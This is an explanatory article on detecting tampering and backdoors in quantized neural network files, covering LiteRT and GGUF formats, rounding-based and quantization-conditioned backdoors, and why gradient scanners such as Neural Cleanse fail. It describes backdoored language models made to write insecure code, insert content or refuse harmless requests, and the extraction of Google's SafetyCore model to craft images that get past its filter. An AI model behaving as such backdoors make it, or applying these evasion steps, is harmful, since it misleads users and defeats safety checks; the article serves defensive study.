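# Detecting tampering in quantized neural networks when gradient-based defences cannot be run

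## Integer-format models and the ways they are tampered with

A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the network does its task well. Activations are the values that pass from one layer to the next while the network runs. A gradient measures how much an output or the error would change if one weight or input value changed slightly. Training uses gradients, as do many well-known methods for finding malicious behaviour in a trained network.

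Quantization means storing a network's numbers as low-precision integers, together with scale factors that map the integers back to real values. Developers quantize because integers take less space and many small devices have no hardware for floating-point arithmetic. An integer-format model is a file that stores a network's weights as integers and is used to run the network, not to train it further. Such files are common in phone apps, sensors and the language models that people run on their own computers. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) report in *Mind the Gap* that one family of these files includes over 70,000 shared models, with more than 100 million downloads.

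Tampering is any unauthorised change to a model's weights or structure, made before, during or after quantization. It is harder to detect in an integer-format model because the standard tools for these files do not compute gradients. This leaves simpler checks, most of which depend on knowing exactly how a weight becomes an integer.

### Four weights, quantized by hand

LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite, is Google's software for running networks on phones and small devices; its files end in .tflite. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* gives one formula for 8-bit numbers:

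real value = scale × (stored integer − zero point)

Dequantizing a number means applying this formula. A converter does the reverse. It divides the real value by the scale, adds the zero point, rounds to the nearest integer and clips the result to the allowed range. For weights, the specification fixes the zero point at 0 and the range at −127 to 127. A common choice of scale maps the largest weight in the group to 127. For example, if the largest of four weights is 0.635, the scale is 0.635 ÷ 127 = 0.005.

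| Original weight | Weight ÷ scale | Stored integer | Dequantized value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.635 | 127 | 127 | 0.635 | 0 |
| −0.312 | −62.4 | −62 | −0.310 | 0.002 |
| 0.018 | 3.6 | 4 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| −0.0012 | −0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0012 |

The quantization step, the change in a weight's real value when its stored integer changes by one, is 0.005, so rounding to the nearest integer never leaves an error above half a step, 0.0025. The third weight is stored as 4, as any original value between 0.0175 and 0.0225 would be, so the file keeps no trace of which value it was. Attackers have used this loss of information, and they have also used the fact that a weight rounded the wrong way is hard to spot. If a converter rounded 3.6 down to 3 instead of up to 4, the weight would come back as 0.015, an error of 0.003 that nobody would notice by looking at that weight alone.

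Activations use the zero point because many layers produce no negative values, and a range centred on zero would waste half the integers. With a scale of 0.01 and a zero point of −128, the integers from −128 to 127 cover the real values from 0 to 2.55. Weights use a zero point of 0 for speed. A non-zero value would add a term to every multiplication, and the device would have to compute that term afresh for each input.

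### What the different files store

A full-integer .tflite file stores weights as int8 (8-bit signed integers), usually with a separate scale for each output channel of a layer. The biases, constants that each layer adds to its sums, are 32-bit integers whose scale must equal the layer's input scale times its weight scale. The file also stores a scale and a zero point for each set of activations. To set these, the converter needs the range of the activations, which, unlike the range of the weights, appears only when the network runs. The developer must therefore supply a calibration set of around 100 to 500 typical inputs, according to Google's *Post-training quantization*. The file still accepts and returns floating-point numbers, and uses them for any operation that lacks an integer version, unless the developer forces integers throughout, as 8-bit microcontrollers require.

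Weight-only files need no calibration. LiteRT calls its version "dynamic range" quantization, and its converter turns only the weights into 8-bit integers. Activations stay in floating point, but LiteRT quantizes them at run time wherever it has a fast integer routine. Both kinds of file are about a quarter of the original size.

Language models for home computers mostly come as GGUF files, the format used by llama.cpp and ollama. Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification, says each file starts with a header, followed by metadata such as the architecture and author, then an entry for each array of weights with its name, shape, number type and position, and finally the weights. One file can mix several number types. Many of these are block formats, in which a short run of weights shares a scale. Q8_0 stores 32 int8 weights and one 16-bit scale in 34 bytes, according to docs.rs'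 *Module quant_std*, the documentation of a GGUF programming library. Q4_0 fits 32 weights into 18 bytes by packing two 4-bit codes into each byte. Each code runs from 0 to 15, and the weight is the scale times (code − 8).

The most widely used GGUF types, the k-quants, are more elaborate and group weights into superblocks of 256. In the 4-bit version, each superblock has eight sub-blocks of 32 weights, each with its own scale and minimum. The minimum is an offset that the program adds back after multiplying. The quantizer also quantizes the scales and minimums, and keeps a pair of floating-point numbers per superblock to restore them. As Egashira and colleagues describe, it tries slightly different scales and keeps the one that leaves the smallest overall error, rather than simply taking the scale from the largest weight. In names such as Q4_K_M, the last letter indicates how many layers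 get more than the nominal four bits.

When checking a quantized model file, it matters whether a code or a scale was changed. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that changing a stored code moves one weight by at least a full step, while slightly changing a scale moves every weight in the block by less than a step.

### Backdoors, and why good accuracy does not clear a model

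Most of the research on tampering deals with backdoors, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The trigger can be a small square in the corner of a photograph or an odd word in a sentence. In a face-recognition lock, it might be a particular pair of glasses that makes the system take any wearer for the administrator. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) describes a backdoored model with two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right, and attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output.

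A developer who receives a quantized model will normally compare its accuracy on a test set with the original's, as Google's documentation recommends. But a test set of ordinary inputs contains no triggers, so it doesn't activate the backdoor, and the attacker has good reason to keep clean accuracy unchanged. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in image classifiers solely by changing how the quantizer rounded the weights, and compared the results with untampered quantizations of the same networks. The table gives some of their results in per cent. VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ViT are standard image classifiers, and the datasets range from 10 classes (CIFAR-10) to 200 (Tiny-ImageNet).

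| Network and dataset | Bits | Accuracy, honest | Accuracy, tampered | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 64.08 | 63.22 | 100.00 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 8 | 65.41 | 65.02 | 83.61 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 79.42 | 83.78 | 99.98 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 92.10 | 88.94 | 35.10 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 53.40 | 20.48 | 95.25 |

In the first row, tampering lowered accuracy by 0.86 points. Honest 4-bit quantization had already lowered the same network's accuracy by 1.16 points from 65.24, so a developer expecting some loss would see nothing odd. In the third row, the tampered model is the more accurate one on clean inputs, probably because the malicious quantizer also tunes its rounding to preserve accuracy. In the last row, accuracy drops from 53 to 20 per cent, which a developer would notice. The accuracy test is therefore still worth running to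 catch clumsy tampering, but passing it is only weak evidence that a model has not been tampered with.

Attack success rates also need to be compared with the rate before tampering. The untampered ViT network for Tiny-ImageNet already assigned 30.89 per cent of images with the trigger to the attacker's class, presumably because the attack fits its trigger to the network it targets. For that network, a rate of 31 per cent would therefore not be evidence of a backdoor. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, the rate before tampering was 0.26 per cent.

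### Four points at which tampering enters

An attacker can put a backdoor in a model before it is quantized by poisoning the training data, planting the backdoor as the contractor who trains the model, or supplying a pretrained model that already contains one. Quantization then copies the backdoor into the integer model. The integers themselves show no sign of tampering, because the quantization was done correctly. The backdoor is also present in the floating-point model, so a scan of that model may find it.

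That chance is smaller with a quantization-conditioned backdoor, which is inactive in the floating-point model and becomes active once someone quantizes it. The attack is possible because many different floating-point models quantize to the same integer file, as with the 4 in the worked example, and one of them can be harmless while the file is not. Ma and colleagues demonstrated this for .tflite files. Egashira and colleagues did so for GGUF, with three language models and nine k-quant types. The quantized versions behaved badly more often than the full-precision ones, by up to 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting chosen content into answers and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. Quantization itself was the trigger, so the prompt needed no special word. The person who quantizes the model may be innocent, and with GGUF is often a volunteer who converts a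 popular model and uploads the result. However, the attacker has to anticipate the quantization method, and Chen and colleagues note that even a minor change in how the quantizer rounds can weaken or remove the effect.

The third opportunity comes during quantization, and the table above shows results for this kind of attack. The original floating-point model remains clean. A compromised tool, or a service that quantizes models for customers, rounds selected weights in the wrong direction, so each stored integer differs from the correct value by at most one. Using fewer bits lets the attacker change the weights more, since each step is larger. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 87.77 per cent at 4 bits and 35.10 per cent at 8. But 8 bits do not protect models in general, as the rate stayed above 98 per cent for ViT on all three datasets and for BERT, a language network,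 on three of six text tasks.

Digital signatures do not rule out tampering during quantization. Liu and Tsai observe that the organisation that signs a language model's original weights is usually not the one that publishes the quantized file. The second party can sign its own file, but that signature shows only who released the file, not that it was made from the signed weights. A dishonest quantizer can therefore validly sign a backdoored file.

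Finally, someone can alter the model after quantization. Editing the file allows far larger changes than manipulating the rounding does. An attacker can change the 4 in the worked example to 120, change a scale, or add a new branch to the network's structure. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI models on phones, describes an attacker who extracts the model from a traffic-sign recognition app, plants a backdoor, puts the model back and then sticks the trigger on real signs. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores several other attacks, on microcontrollers, using the standard ten-point scale for the severity of security flaws. Malicious model updates scored highest at 7.5, followed by rewriting the device's memory at 6.1 and fault injection, which means disturbing the hardware so that it makes errors, at 5.7. Changes in memory can leave the file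 on disk untouched, and flipping a single bit can turn a stored 4 into −124.

SafetyCore, an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024, shows how exposed a model on a phone can be. Its network detects nudity in images, and Google Messages blurs the ones it flags. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) searched the service's files on a Pixel 6 and recognised the model by the four characters "TFL3" near the start of a .tflite file. They dequantized its int8 weights with the formula given above to produce a floating-point copy that behaved much like the original. They then used gradients from the copy to make faint changes to harmless photographs. When they sent these photographs to an Android phone, Messages blurred them and displayed a warning. The same method can also get explicit images past the filter.

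They altered the images and left the network on the phone with the weights Google had shipped, so SafetyCore is a case of extraction and evasion. The traffic-sign attack would also require putting a changed file back. But it would begin with the same steps they took, and the integer format did not prevent those. A defender can make the same floating-point copy.

### What the checker has to work with

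Which of these changes a checker can find depends heavily on what the checker has. The best case is a reference copy, a version of the model that the checker trusts, that is the exact file the honest producer released. Comparing the two files byte by byte exposes any later edit, however small, but not a backdoor that was already there when the producer made the trusted copy.

Often the checker has the floating-point parent instead. The checker can then use re-derivation, repeating the quantization from the trusted parent and comparing the result with the file received. If the exact settings are unknown, the checker can still dequantize the file and measure how far each weight is from its counterpart in the parent, which Chen and colleagues propose as a way to catch manipulated rounding. Both methods assume that the parent is trustworthy. If it carries a backdoor, active or not, honest quantization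 produces exactly the file under suspicion, so Liu and Tsai say that re-derivation cannot detect malicious source weights.

Someone who downloads a quantized model from a stranger may have only the file. They can inspect its integers and scales for patterns that an ordinary quantizer would not produce, run the model on test inputs, or rebuild a floating-point copy and scan that. Someone who has only a running device, such as a sealed camera, cannot read the integers. They can present inputs and observe the outputs, but they can check the weights in memory only if the manufacturer built in a way to do so.

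## Why gradient-based scanners fail on integer models

Researchers designed and tested the best-known backdoor scanners on floating-point models. These scanners need more than a model's final answer. Neural Cleanse needs gradients, ABS needs internal activations, and MNTD needs raw output scores. The software that runs an integer model may not provide these values, or the values may be too coarse to use. Better software fixes only the first problem, so anyone checking a model needs to know which one they face.

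### How Neural Cleanse finds a trigger

Neural Cleanse works by trigger inversion, which uses gradient descent to search for the smallest input pattern that forces a given output. Gradient descent changes a set of values in many small steps, using the gradient to choose a direction that reduces the error each time.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a class as suspect if an unusually small change is enough to make the network assign every input to it. Making a clean traffic-sign network classify every photograph as a stop sign requires altering a large part of each photograph. If the network has a backdoor for stop signs, adding the trigger is enough. The smallest change that works is then no larger than the trigger, which attackers keep small to avoid notice.

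The checker needs the network, some correctly labelled clean images and a fast processor. The search adjusts two things. The mask is a grid with one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, and the pattern gives a colour for each pixel. Together they change an image as follows:

new pixel = (1 − mask) × original pixel + mask × pattern

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, 1 replaces it with the pattern, and a fraction blends the two. If the original brightness is 0.2, the pattern 1.0 and the mask 0.25, the new brightness is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.4. The mask allows fractions because gradient descent needs values that it can change gradually, even though a sticker on a real sign either covers a point or doesn't.

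For a given target class, the search tries to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = classification error for the target class + λ × sum of the mask values

The classification error is large when the network gives the target class a low probability, so reducing it tends to make the mask cover more of the image. The sum of the mask values measures the trigger's size, so reducing it makes the mask cover less. The number λ (lambda) balances the two, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the trigger still sent more than 99 per cent of the clean images to the target class. Each step requires the gradient of the loss with respect to every mask and pattern value. Computing the classification error's part of that gradient involves tracing each pixel's effect through every layer of the network.

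The checker does not know which class the attacker chose, so the computer runs a separate search for each one. For a network that recognises 1,283 people's faces, a search took 14.6 seconds on average and the whole scan took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Stopping the searches early, then finishing only those for the most suspicious classes and a random sample for comparison, reduced the scan time to 1.3 hours.

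The scan ends with one trigger size per class and a test for outliers among them. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, measures how spread out the sizes are. To find it, one takes each size's distance from the median, and then the median of those distances. Each class then gets a score:

anomaly index = distance from the median ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

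Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored networks and clean versions of them. The index was above 3 for every infected network and below 2 for every clean one. The recovered triggers were always smaller than the planted ones, sometimes slightly (14.71 against 16 for traffic signs) and sometimes by a factor of ten. The test also flagged 23 uninfected classes in one of the infected face-recognition networks and one in another. It assumes that most classes are clean, because the median has to represent an ordinary class. An attacker may also try to evade the basic search with a trigger that works only on certain classes of input.

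### What ABS and MNTD need

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) looks for single neurons that can change the network's prediction. It alters the activation of one internal neuron at a time and measures the effect on the output, so it has to read and overwrite internal activations. Ma and colleagues group it with Neural Cleanse as a white-box method, meaning one that needs access to the model's gradients or activations.

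Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) uses only a network's outputs. Its user trains many "shadow" networks, some clean and some with backdoors, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. Quantization changes logits, and according to Ma and colleagues, MNTD's reliance on logits makes it sensitive to anything that alters them, including the shadow networks' architecture and how long they trained.

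### Software without a backward pass

The forward pass runs a network from input to output. To compute gradients, a training framework records each operation in the forward pass, then works back from the output, multiplying the operations' derivatives together. This backward pass works only if someone has written a derivative rule for every operation on the path.

Quantized operations usually have no gradient function. In PyTorch, a widely used training framework, "only the forward pass is supported for quantized operators", according to PyTorch's *Quantization*. In *Can we calculate gradients for quantized models?*, the user yyl-github-1896 tried to compute the gradient anyway and got an error that the result "does not require grad and does not have a grad_fn", meaning PyTorch had no record of operations to work back through. A forum reply confirmed that most quantized operations lack a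 gradient function. PyTorch also packs quantized weights into a special layout for speed, which leaves no ordinary arrays of weights for a backward pass to use.

There is at least one exception. PyTorch's source code contains a backward function for the linear layer in dynamic quantization, PyTorch's counterpart to LiteRT's dynamic range format. The function unpacks the integer weights and computes the gradient of the layer's input in floating point. An earlier version could also quantize the gradient, but the developers disabled that after it hurt a speech-recognition model, according to PyTorch's change note *disableing quantizing gradient in 8bw*. The function's source file is missing from PyTorch's list of core library sources, so an ordinary installation may not include the function. The layer is still available, and its PyTorch reference page, *Linear*, describes the weights as "non-learnable"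 and the inputs and outputs as floating-point numbers. That rules out training the weights but does not settle whether a gradient can reach the input, which a trigger search needs.

Support for gradients can differ between operations and between builds of the same tool, so a checker should test it before relying on a scan. One way is to request the gradient of a class score with respect to the input image, without a penalty on trigger size. If the tool returns an error or only zeros, trigger inversion will not work in that setup. The test is worth repeating for a second class, since the two gradients should differ.

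### Why rounding has a slope of zero

Suppose that a tool does have a backward pass and applies the exact derivative of every operation. It will still fail if the model rounds its activations. With the activation settings used earlier, a scale of 0.01 and a zero point of −128, rounding works like this:

| Activation before rounding | Activation ÷ scale | Stored integer | Value after dequantizing |
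|---|---|---|---|
| 1.231 | 123.1 | −5 | 1.23 |
| 1.234 | 123.4 | −5 | 1.23 |
| 1.236 | 123.6 | −4 | 1.24 |
| 1.239 | 123.9 | −4 | 1.24 |

The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. For example, when activations are rounded to two decimal places, an activation that rises from 1.231 to 1.234 still rounds to 1.23, so the slope is zero. At 1.235 the rounded value jumps by 0.01, and the slope does not exist at that point. The backward pass multiplies derivatives along each path, so one zero makes the whole product zero. If the model rounds the activations at some layer and no path goes around that layer, the gradient at every pixel is zero and gives the search no direction to move in.

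Over a longer distance, the rounded value does follow the activation. When the activation goes from 1.00 to 2.00, so does the rounded value, which gives an average slope of 1. Methods for estimating gradients through quantized layers use this average in place of the true derivative, which gives useful but approximate gradients. According to the forum reply, the framework does not compute the model's true gradients even in quantization-aware training, in which developers simulate rounding while they train a network.

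Rounded weights do not have this effect on a trigger search, because the search changes the input, not the weights. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.018 became the integer 4, which dequantizes to 0.020. An activation x contributes 0.020 × x to the next layer through this weight, so the slope is 0.020 instead of 0.018, which is slightly wrong but not zero. The problem would arise only when training the weight, since moving it from 0.018 to 0.019 leaves the stored integer at 4.

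Weight-only formats are easier to scan with gradients than full-integer ones. If a program dequantizes the weights and does the rest of the arithmetic in floating point, using operations that have derivative rules, gradients can flow through the integer weights to the input. QLoRA, a method for fine-tuning large language models, relies on this to pass gradients through a model's fixed 4-bit weights and train a small set of extra weights. The same integers can therefore give usable gradients in one program and an error in another. LiteRT's dynamic range files count as weight-only, but LiteRT may still round the activations at run time, so a format's name is not a reliable guide to whether gradients will be usable.

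### Hidden activations, slow inference and coarse outputs

In 2021, Ma and colleagues judged it infeasible to compute gradients or activations from a .tflite file. They thought a user might be able to read the weights out of the file and rebuild the network in a format that Neural Cleanse and ABS can use, but TensorFlow Lite offered no tool for this. The user would have to extract the integers, match them to the right architecture and reproduce how the software applies the scale factors. Guyomard and colleagues later did much the same for the SafetyCore model, so "infeasible" is too strong. The work still takes skill and time, which may stop an ordinary user.

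Speed was another obstacle. On Ma and colleagues' test PC, TensorFlow Lite took about 6 seconds to classify one image with an int8 model, because it had no fast integer routines for that kind of processor. A Neural Cleanse scan with 1,000 steps for each of ten classes needs at least 10,000 forward passes, even with only one image per step. At 6 seconds each, these would take almost 17 hours, and a useful search needs many images per step. Each quantized version also needs its own scan, so the total scanning time grows with the number of versions. For this reason, Ma and colleagues expected most users to scan only the floating-point model.

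MNTD avoids these problems with gradients and activations, but it depends on the model's output scores. An int8 output can take only 256 values, from −128 to 127. If the output scale is 0.1 and the zero point is 0, logits of 4.32 and 4.28 both become 43. A classifier trained on values like 4.32 will not work well on values like 43. Dequantizing the output restores the original units, but both logits become 4.3, so the difference between them is lost. A model file that returns floating-point numbers has the same limitation if its last layer computes in int8, because each output can still take at most 256 values.

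Coarse outputs also hide small effects. If the model returns probabilities in steps of 1/256, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 doesn't show because both values round to 0. A scanner that replaces gradients by changing the input slightly and comparing the outputs would miss that rise.

Scanners such as ABS and MNTD need access to the numbers, but restoring that access doesn't guarantee detection. Ma and colleagues ran both on models in which quantization had activated the backdoor, and both missed it. The trigger worked on any input, a common kind of backdoor that both methods are supposed to catch. They attribute the failures to the methods' lack of robustness and consider the altered logits one reason MNTD failed.

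### An experiment with five defences

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, measured how well existing defences detect a backdoor before and after quantization. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of 51,839 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The trigger was a white 3 × 3 pixel square, which they stamped in the bottom right corner of 10 per cent of the training images. They relabelled those images as class 0.

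They tested each network in three forms. FP32 is the original, which uses 32-bit floating-point numbers. For INT8, they used PyTorch's dynamic quantization. For INT4, they rounded the weights of all convolutional and linear layers to 4-bit values and converted them back to floating point, so the weights had 4-bit precision but the network still computed in floating point. The backdoor survived in all three forms, as these percentages show.

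| Dataset | Measure | FP32 | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 90.8 | 90.8 | 52.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate | 99.8 | 99.8 | 91.0 |
| GTSRB | Clean accuracy | 96.0 | 96.0 | 95.6 |
| GTSRB | Attack success rate | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.3 |

The next table lists the five defences and the number of networks, out of two, that each one flagged.

| Defence | What it measures | When it flags a network | FP32 | INT8 | INT4 |
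|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Smallest trigger for each class | One class has an anomaly index above 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Activation Clustering | Whether each class's activations, just before the last layer, split into two groups | The groups are clearly separate and the smaller one is sizeable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| STRIP | How undecided the network is about images blended with others | More than 5% of samples give unusually certain answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
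| Spectral Signatures | How much the internal representations vary along one main direction | That direction dominates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-Pruning | Neurons that are almost inactive on clean images | More than 0.1% of neurons are inactive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The defences made 2 detections in 10 attempts at FP32, none in 10 at INT8 and 1 in 10 at INT4. Pandey and Ye conclude that INT8 quantization neutralises all the defences they tested. However, four of the five had already failed on the floating-point networks, so their failures at INT8 cannot be attributed to quantization. The only evidence for an effect of INT8 is that Neural Cleanse flagged two networks before quantization and missed them afterwards.

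Pandey and Ye suggest that the four defences failed at FP32 because they used the original papers' standard settings without tuning. The test protocol is another likely explanation. As they describe it, each defence received the network and a set of clean images. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned examples in the data they receive, and STRIP looks for inputs that carry a trigger, but a clean set contains neither. STRIP's threshold is the fifth percentile of the clean images' scores, so about 5 per cent of clean images fall below it whether or not the network has a backdoor. Wang and colleagues describe Fine-Pruning, which was never meant as a detector, as a repair method for users who already know that their model is infected.

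Pandey and Ye report no results for clean networks, so their tests give no false alarm rate for any of the defences. A detector that flags every network would also score 2 out of 2 at FP32. This is less of a worry for Neural Cleanse, because Wang and colleagues tested it on six clean networks and none exceeded the threshold. But they used other networks and settings, so the scan may have behaved differently in Pandey and Ye's tests.

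### Why did Neural Cleanse stop working at INT8?

Pandey and Ye give the trigger sizes that Neural Cleanse found for CIFAR-10. The last column shows the result of the formula above for class 0, the backdoored class.

| Form | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Median of all ten | MAD | Anomaly index, class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 215.6 | 296.5 | 275.9 | 282.1 | 15.4 | 2.91 |
| INT8 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 0.0 | undefined (0 ÷ 0) |
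| INT4 | 222.9 | 284.9 | 189.5 | 246.1 | 33.9 | 0.46 |

At FP32, the trigger size for class 0 is 66.5 below the median. Dividing by 1.4826 × 15.4, or 22.8, gives an index of 2.91, which is above the threshold of 2. At INT4, class 0 is only 23.2 below the median and the sizes are more spread out, so its index is just 0.46. Class 2, which has no backdoor, has a smaller trigger than class 0. This is not very surprising, because the network has changed so much that it classifies only 52.7 per cent of clean images correctly. At INT8, every class has the same trigger size, so the test divides zero by zero. Software can avoid the error by adding a tiny number to the denominator, but the index is then 0 for every class and the test flags none of them.

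The floating-point scan was not very precise either. The planted square covers nine pixels, or 27 values counting red, green and blue separately, but the search ended at a size of 215.6. The comparison is rough because Pandey and Ye describe size as the mask multiplied by the pattern. Still, their search seems to have found an outlier without getting close to the real trigger, whereas Wang and colleagues' searches found triggers smaller than the planted one.

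Pandey and Ye explain the identical INT8 sizes by the shape of the loss. They say that rounding the weights turns a smooth loss into flat areas and sudden jumps, so the gradient gives little guidance and the searches for all classes end in the same poor solution. This is doubtful for two reasons. First, the search changes the input, and rounded weights do not flatten the network's response to its input, as the weight of 0.020 showed. Second, 4-bit weights have at most 16 levels, against 256 for 8-bit weights, so any flattening should be worse at INT4. Yet the INT4 searches gave a different size for each listed class, and on GTSRB the INT4 scan still found the backdoor.

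More likely, the "INT8" network was a floating-point network with a quantized last layer. PyTorch's dynamic quantization covers linear layers but not convolutional ones, according to PyTorch's table of supported layers, and ResNet-18 consists almost entirely of convolutions. In the CIFAR-10 version, the only linear layer is the last one, which has 512 × 10 = 5,120 of the network's about 11 million weights. This would also explain why the "INT8" network's clean accuracy and attack success rate match the FP32 figures to the decimal on both datasets.

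One layer is enough to break the scan, because every path from the pixels to the class scores passes through it. If PyTorch had no derivative rule for that layer, the search would have treated the classification error as a constant. The loss also includes the size penalty, which PyTorch can differentiate without using the network, so the search would have run without raising an error like the forum user's. For 1,000 steps, it would only have made the mask smaller, in the same way for each class. If all ten searches began with the same mask, they would have ended with ten masks of identical size, as in the table.

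This explanation is an inference from the published settings and numbers. It accounts for the equal sizes but does not predict the value 27.9, which depends on the starting mask and the details of the optimiser. PyTorch's source code contains a backward function for this kind of layer, which is evidence against the explanation. If Pandey and Ye's installation included that function, information about the class would have reached the mask, and the sizes should have differed. Their benchmark code is public, so someone could settle the question by removing the size penalty and running the INT8 search again. PyTorch will stop with an error if the classification error has no gradient, but will keep running if the search is stuck on a flat area.

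The INT4 result on GTSRB suggests that the scan fails because the last layer lacks a derivative, rather than because 8-bit rounding erases the difference between the infected class and the others. The INT4 network was a floating-point copy with rounded weights, and Neural Cleanse flagged it. A checker should therefore be able to restore the scan by running it on a floating-point copy with the same rounded weights as the integer model. If rounding had erased the difference, the scan could not be restored.

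### Scanning the floating-point model first

Pandey and Ye recommend running backdoor scans before quantization, while the model is still in floating point. This is sensible for ordinary backdoors but does not help against quantization-conditioned ones. Ma and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, STRIP, ABS and MNTD on floating-point models with such backdoors, and none detected them.

*Nearest is Not Dearest* (2024) also reports that current defences have limitations against these attacks. It proposes EFRAP, a method that learns to round some weights away from the nearest integer rather than looking for a trigger. This rounding is meant to disrupt the backdoor while keeping accuracy on clean inputs high. EFRAP protects people who quantize a model themselves, but not those who receive a finished integer file. Google's TensorFlow Lite team told Ma and colleagues that adjusting its converter software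 would not prevent the attack either, because the weakness comes from post-training quantization in general.

A scan of the floating-point model also misses tampering done during or after quantization. To find such a backdoor by trigger inversion, the checker has to scan the weights in the integer file.

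## Rebuilding a floating-point copy so that scanners can run

A checker who has only an integer file can still run Neural Cleanse on its weights. The integers and scales in the file determine each weight's real value, so the checker can use them to build a floating-point copy of the network in a training framework that computes gradients. The copy has to be built from the received file because the developer's original model may not contain the backdoor.

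The procedure has six steps:

1. Read the graph, which lists the network's operations in order and the arrays that each one takes and produces. A .tflite file follows a published schema, so a program can turn it into readable text that includes every integer, scale and zero point.
2. Dequantize the weights and biases. With an input scale of 0.01 and a weight scale of 0.005, a stored bias of 2,400 becomes 2,400 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.12.
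3. Rebuild the layers in a framework such as PyTorch and load the dequantized values.
4. Decide whether the copy should round its activations as the device does.
5. Run the file and the copy on the same inputs and compare the outputs.
6. Run the scanner on the copy.

In practice, a checker can recover a model's layers from its .tflite file, although Ma and colleagues wrote that such a file has no architecture associated with it. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, rebuilt 226 phone models from their files alone.

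The graph is worth inspecting before conversion. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack, DeepPayload, which adds a trigger detector and a conditional branch to a finished model. The branch is visible in the graph, but if a converter drops it because it contains an unfamiliar operation, the checker will scan a clean copy of a tampered model.

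A checker can write the layers by hand or use a converter. Wei and colleagues rebuilt trainable versions of models from Android apps and checked that they matched the originals, but they did this to retrain the models with backdoors and put them back in the apps. Converters mostly work through ONNX, a file format for moving models between frameworks. Guyomard and colleagues list tools that bring ONNX and .tflite models into PyTorch, but they found none for ExecuTorch, PyTorch's own format for phones and small devices.

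### Plain arithmetic or emulated rounding

A plain copy takes its weight values from the file and keeps its activations in floating point. Its gradients are exact, but they are the gradients of a network that differs slightly from the one on the device. An emulated copy also reproduces the rounding of activations, by converting them to integers and back wherever the file gives a scale and zero point for them. This rounding has the zero slope described earlier, so an emulated copy needs a substitute for the true gradient.

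Ma and colleagues built an emulator because TensorFlow Lite was so slow on their PC. It applies the same quantization but stores each integer as a 32-bit floating-point number, 5.0 instead of 5, so the computer can use its fast floating-point routines. One pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 took about 83 hours in TensorFlow Lite, at 6 seconds per image, and about 2 minutes in the emulator. At that speed, the 10,000 forward passes take 24 seconds instead of almost 17 hours. The emulator loses little precision, because 32-bit floating point represents every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly, and the sums in an int8 layer seldom get that large. However, each form of quantization may need its own emulator, since some use one scale per layer and others one per channel.

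A plain copy should usually be enough for a backdoor in the weights. Ma and colleagues prepared three CIFAR-10 networks so that quantization to 8-bit weights and activations would activate a backdoor. They then quantized the same networks with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, which have much finer steps. The attack success rate was between 99.3 and 99.8 per cent in both cases, so the backdoor did not depend on coarse activations. An attacker could in principle design a backdoor that does, and a plain copy might not contain it. Emulation is therefore safer if the checker can get it to work.

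### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator keeps the rounding in the forward pass. For the backward pass, *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (2025) defines it as applying the usual rules of differentiation, then replacing the quantizer's derivative with the constant 1.

Suppose a trigger search is adjusting one pixel with value 0.617. The first layer multiplies it by 2.0. The copy rounds the result using the earlier scale of 0.01, and the next layer multiplies the rounded value by 0.5 to give the target class's score. Suppose also that the loss falls by 1 for each unit the score rises, so its derivative with respect to the score is −1.

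| | Exact derivative | Straight-through estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before rounding | 1.234 | 1.234 |
| Activation after rounding | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Score | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| Slope used for rounding | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient at the pixel | −1 × 0.5 × 0 × 2.0 = 0 | −1 × 0.5 × 1 × 2.0 = −1 |
| Pixel after one step of size 0.01 | 0.617 | 0.627 |
| New activation after rounding | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| New score | 0.615 | 0.625 |

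The pixel's value never changes with the exact derivative, but the estimator increases it, which raises the score. With a smaller step size, such as 0.0001, the rounded activation would stay at 1.23 at first while the pixel's value kept increasing. After six steps the pixel would reach 0.6176, giving an activation of 1.2352, which rounds to 1.24.

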